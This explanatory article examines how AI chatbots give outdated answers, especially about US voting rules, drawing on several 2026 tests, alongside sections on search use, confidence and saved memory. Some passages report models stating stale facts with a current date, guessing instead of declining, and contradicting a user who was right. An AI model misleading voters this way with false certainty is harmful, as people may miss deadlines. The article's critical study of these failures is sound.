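A search can supply facts that came too late for training, but the model has to decide to search. All six models in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's tests had web search available. When a response cited no sources, which probably means that the model hadn't searched, only a third of the answers were complete. Across all English answers, 71% were accurate and complete. (The models may have skipped the search more often on particular kinds of question, so the missing search may not explain the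 whole gap.)

In the blog post *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, shubhamg gave two Claude models a search tool and tested whether they would use it or answer from memory when asked about an episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld*. Opus 4.8 searched in at most 17% of calls and answered wrongly from memory in over a third. Opus 5 searched in 8% of calls when set to think briefly and in 100% when set to think at length. None of its 33 answers from memory was wrong. The test used one question about a fact that never changed, so it shows how readily the models relied on memory but not how they handle outdated facts.

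The search also has to find a current source. Arizona lets voters confirm their identity after election day if officials can't match the signature on a mail ballot. The deadline used to be five business days, but for the 2026 elections it is five calendar days. Every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the old deadline. After a Tuesday election, the old deadline falls on the following Tuesday and the new one on Sunday, so a voter who believed the models could be two days late. All the models did poorly on Arizona, so De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that current information about the deadline is hard to find.

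*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* test of six chatbots with more than 3,000 voter guides. The chatbots often gave incorrect information because they cited inaccurate websites, many of which seemed to be partly AI-written. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that wasn't on the ballot.

Even a model that finds the newer source may not use it correctly. When Poikarayil and colleagues placed updates beside familiar facts, small models often kept to the familiar facts. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) found that giving models updated facts can make their multi-step reasoning worse than giving them none.

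Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* reports that when asked about Germany's restaurant tax in July 2026, Google AI Mode replied that the reduced rate of 7% had expired at the end of 2023. An earlier reduction did expire then, but the 7% rate has applied again since January 1, 2026. An article from 2024 could therefore have been accurate when written and still lead to the wrong answer now. The published results don't include the pages that AI Mode retrieved, so it may have missed newer sources, or found them but relied on an older one.

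### How many answers about voting are outdated

Most tests of chatbots count outdated answers together with other errors, but De la Fuente and colleagues counted them separately. They asked each model 15 ordinary voter questions about each of ten US states, in English and in Spanish, and compared the answers with official sources. An answer counted as outdated if it presented dates from a past election or a recently changed law as current.

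| Rating | Share of English answers |
| --- | --- |
| Accurate and complete | 71% |
| Correct but incomplete or unclear | 16% |
| Outdated | 6% |
| Inaccurate for another reason | 6% |

About half of the factual errors were outdated information. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave outdated answers to 20% of the English questions. That was about 30 of the roughly 54 outdated answers from all six models. Only about 3% of the other five models' answers were outdated.

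The Institute for Strategic Dialogue chose states partly because their rules had changed recently or might soon change, so these rates are probably higher than the national average. It ran each question once and tested five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack some of the instructions and safeguards in the consumer apps.

Recently changed laws caused some of the worst results. A court ruled in 2025 that Pennsylvania can't reject a mail ballot only because the voter misdated the envelope or left the date off. All six models gave the old rule in at least one of the two languages. Several also said that a witness to a Minnesota absentee ballot must be a notary or a registered voter in the state, although any adult US citizen has been allowed to be a witness since 2024.

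As in STALE, the wording of the question affected the answers. Utah asks mail voters for four digits of an identification number, but officials can still verify a ballot by its signature if the digits are missing. When asked directly about this rule, the models mentioned the signature in 10 of 12 responses. Of 36 responses to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained the signature check. Omitting the signature check is not an outdated belief, but it could lead a voter who forgot the digits to wrongly conclude that the ballot was void.

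*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a later test of better-known consumer products. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put common searches to seven AI services. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. The rate was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT.

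These figures don't separate outdated answers from other errors. If the errors split evenly, as they did in June, about 7% of the answers would be outdated, but this is a rough guess because the questions and products differ. Many of the errors were fairly harmless, and only 5.9% of the answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports much better results from a test of ChatGPT and Google's AI. According to CyberScoop, the error rate for both fell to zero when the researchers repeated the test in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in 2026. Yet GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT in the June tests, gave outdated rules in Arizona and Pennsylvania. An assistant can apparently answer one list of voter questions without error and still fail on another that includes recent legal changes.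 ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were also incomplete 88.9% of the time, which an error rate doesn't capture.

Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a much higher figure from the company Forum AI, which found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. A long answer with one wrong detail counts as a failure, whether or not the detail was out of date.

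Companies have tried to reduce these errors by supplying better sources. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT would show voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works starting in the autumn. Anthropic has a similar partnership. In their October test, Schaul and Duncan found that the partnerships didn't prevent significant errors.

### Changed and unchanged facts

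Search Engine World asked 15 assistants 50 questions in German and English in early July 2026. The correct answer had recently changed for 44 of the questions but not for the other six. The site offers marketing advice, names no author for the article and doesn't publish the answers, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

The assistants gave 242 outdated or wrong answers. The article reports this as 16% of 1,500, but that total includes the unchanged facts. For the changed facts alone, the rate was about 18% (242 of 1,320). Copilot, ERNIE and Mistral together accounted for nearly half of the errors.

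The assistants made no mistakes in 195 answers about the six facts that had not changed. One of the questions was designed to mislead them. A German commission had recommended raising the monthly broadcasting fee to €18.94, and the press discussed the proposal widely, but the fee stayed at €18.36. No assistant claimed that the increase had taken effect.

Search Engine World concludes that assistants miss changes but don't invent them. The first claim is well supported, but the second rests on six well-known facts, such as the US minimum wage and the host of the 2028 Olympics. An invented change was plausible for only one of the six, the broadcasting fee, and a model that never updated anything would also get them all right. STALE has the opposite weakness, since every fact in it has changed. The 242 errors also weren't all old values. Perplexity gave a German tax allowance of €12,816, which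 was neither the 2025 nor the 2026 figure.

The results for individual assistants vary a lot between tests:

| Assistant | De la Fuente and colleagues, June: incomplete or wrong | Search Engine World, July: wrong on changed facts | Gardner, October: wrong or outdated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 11% | 9% | 1 in 10 |
| Claude | 36% | 0% | 1 in 3 |
| Gemini | 16% | 18% | – |
| Copilot | – | 59% | 1 in 4 |

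Claude made no mistakes on the changed facts, but it did poorly on voting in both of the other tests. This is probably partly because one search can find the price of a train ticket, whereas voting rules differ between states and have exceptions. Claude may also have searched more often in some tests than in others, since Search Engine World used the default consumer settings and the June test accessed Claude Sonnet 4.6 through a developer interface. A staleness rate for "Claude" would therefore mean very little unless it was reported with the model, the settings and the questions.

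Search Engine World attributes the differences to searching and says that the assistants that visibly searched every time stayed current. But Copilot also visibly searched and had the worst result, so searching alone is not enough.

### How certain the wrong answers sound

Some of the outdated answers came with a current date. Qwen replied in German that the iPhone 16 was Apple's current line "as of July 2026", although the iPhone 17 had been on sale since September 2025. In English, on the same day, it correctly named the iPhone 17. Mistral gave the 2024 price of Germany's monthly rail and bus pass, €49, as the 2026 price. A date like Qwen's makes an old fact look freshly checked, because it shows only when the model produced the answer. The date on a saved note at least shows when somebody wrote it down.

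Assistants could often decline or warn that their information may be old, but many don't. In 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* found that when the tools couldn't answer a question accurately, they generally gave incorrect or speculative answers instead of declining. Models can differ greatly in how often they decline. In the *Seinfeld* experiment, when asked the question cold and without a search tool, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a wrong answer all 36 times, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 declined all 36 times.

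A model can also contradict a user who is right. In the episode, Jerry takes a lie-detector test, but his friend George is the show's best-known liar. When shubhamg mentioned Jerry in a hastily typed message, Opus 4.8 replied that it was George in 19 of 30 attempts (63%), and Opus 5 did so in two of 30 (7%). With the typing errors removed and the Claude app's standard instructions added, Opus 4.8 made the mistake in five of 30 attempts and Opus 5 in three, a difference that could be chance.

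On a plain question about who took the test, Opus 5 did worse than the older Opus 4.8. It was wrong in 7 of 90 attempts, compared with 1 of 180 for Opus 4.8. Six of the seven errors came at its lowest thinking setting. Opus 5 is much less likely than Opus 4.8 to correct a user wrongly, but it still sometimes gives the same false account with full confidence.

According to Shubhamg, the model sticks to whichever version of a story it can recall most easily, usually because people have retold that version more often. Old public facts could have the same advantage, since years of text mention the previous office-holder and only a few months of text mention the new one. Hossain and colleagues suggest something similar but tested it only indirectly. If this explanation is right, an assistant might tell a voter that Arizona's primary is on August 4 even after the voter correctly gives the date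 as July 21. Neither experiment tested a case like this.

### One cutoff, many notes

Built-in knowledge and saved memories go out of date in the same way, but they differ in who can notice and who can fix the problem.

| | Built-in knowledge | Saved memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date | One training cutoff for the whole model | A separate date for each note, if the system records it |
| Who can confirm a change | Anyone with a current source | Often only the user |
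| Who gets the outdated answer | Potentially everyone who uses the model | One user |
| How to correct it | Retrain the model, or supply the new fact each time | Edit or delete the note |

Because a model has a single training cutoff, developers can give it a simple rule to search whenever a question concerns something that changes often and today's date is well past the cutoff. Notes in a memory store have different dates, so each must be judged separately. The woman's store, for example, may hold an address from March and a preference from last week.

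Public facts also make it easier to estimate how much has changed. Suppose chief executives leave at a steady rate and stay for six years on average (an invented figure). Eighteen months after the cutoff, about 22% of companies will have a new one, so a model relying on training alone should be at most 78% confident that a typical chief executive it names still holds the job. Researchers could replace the invented figure with real ones from a database such as Wikidata.

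Correcting a fact in a model's weights is much harder than editing a note. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tested 24 facts by training each one into a model, followed by ten more, and checking whether the model could still answer questions about the original. When the training for the later facts repeated each one as a plain statement, the model answered only 8% to 9% of questions about the original correctly. More varied training examples for the later facts raised this to only 44% to 48%. By contrast, adding a note about York to a memory store doesn't normally damage the note about the sister's job.

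An assistant with memory can also turn outdated training data into an outdated memory. If it wrongly tells a user in June that the primary is on August 4 and saves that date as part of her voting plan, a newer model might know the right date, or find it by searching, but would still have the wrong one in its context. None of these election tests measured how often this happens. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, for example, deliberately ran every question without earlier conversations or saved information about the user.
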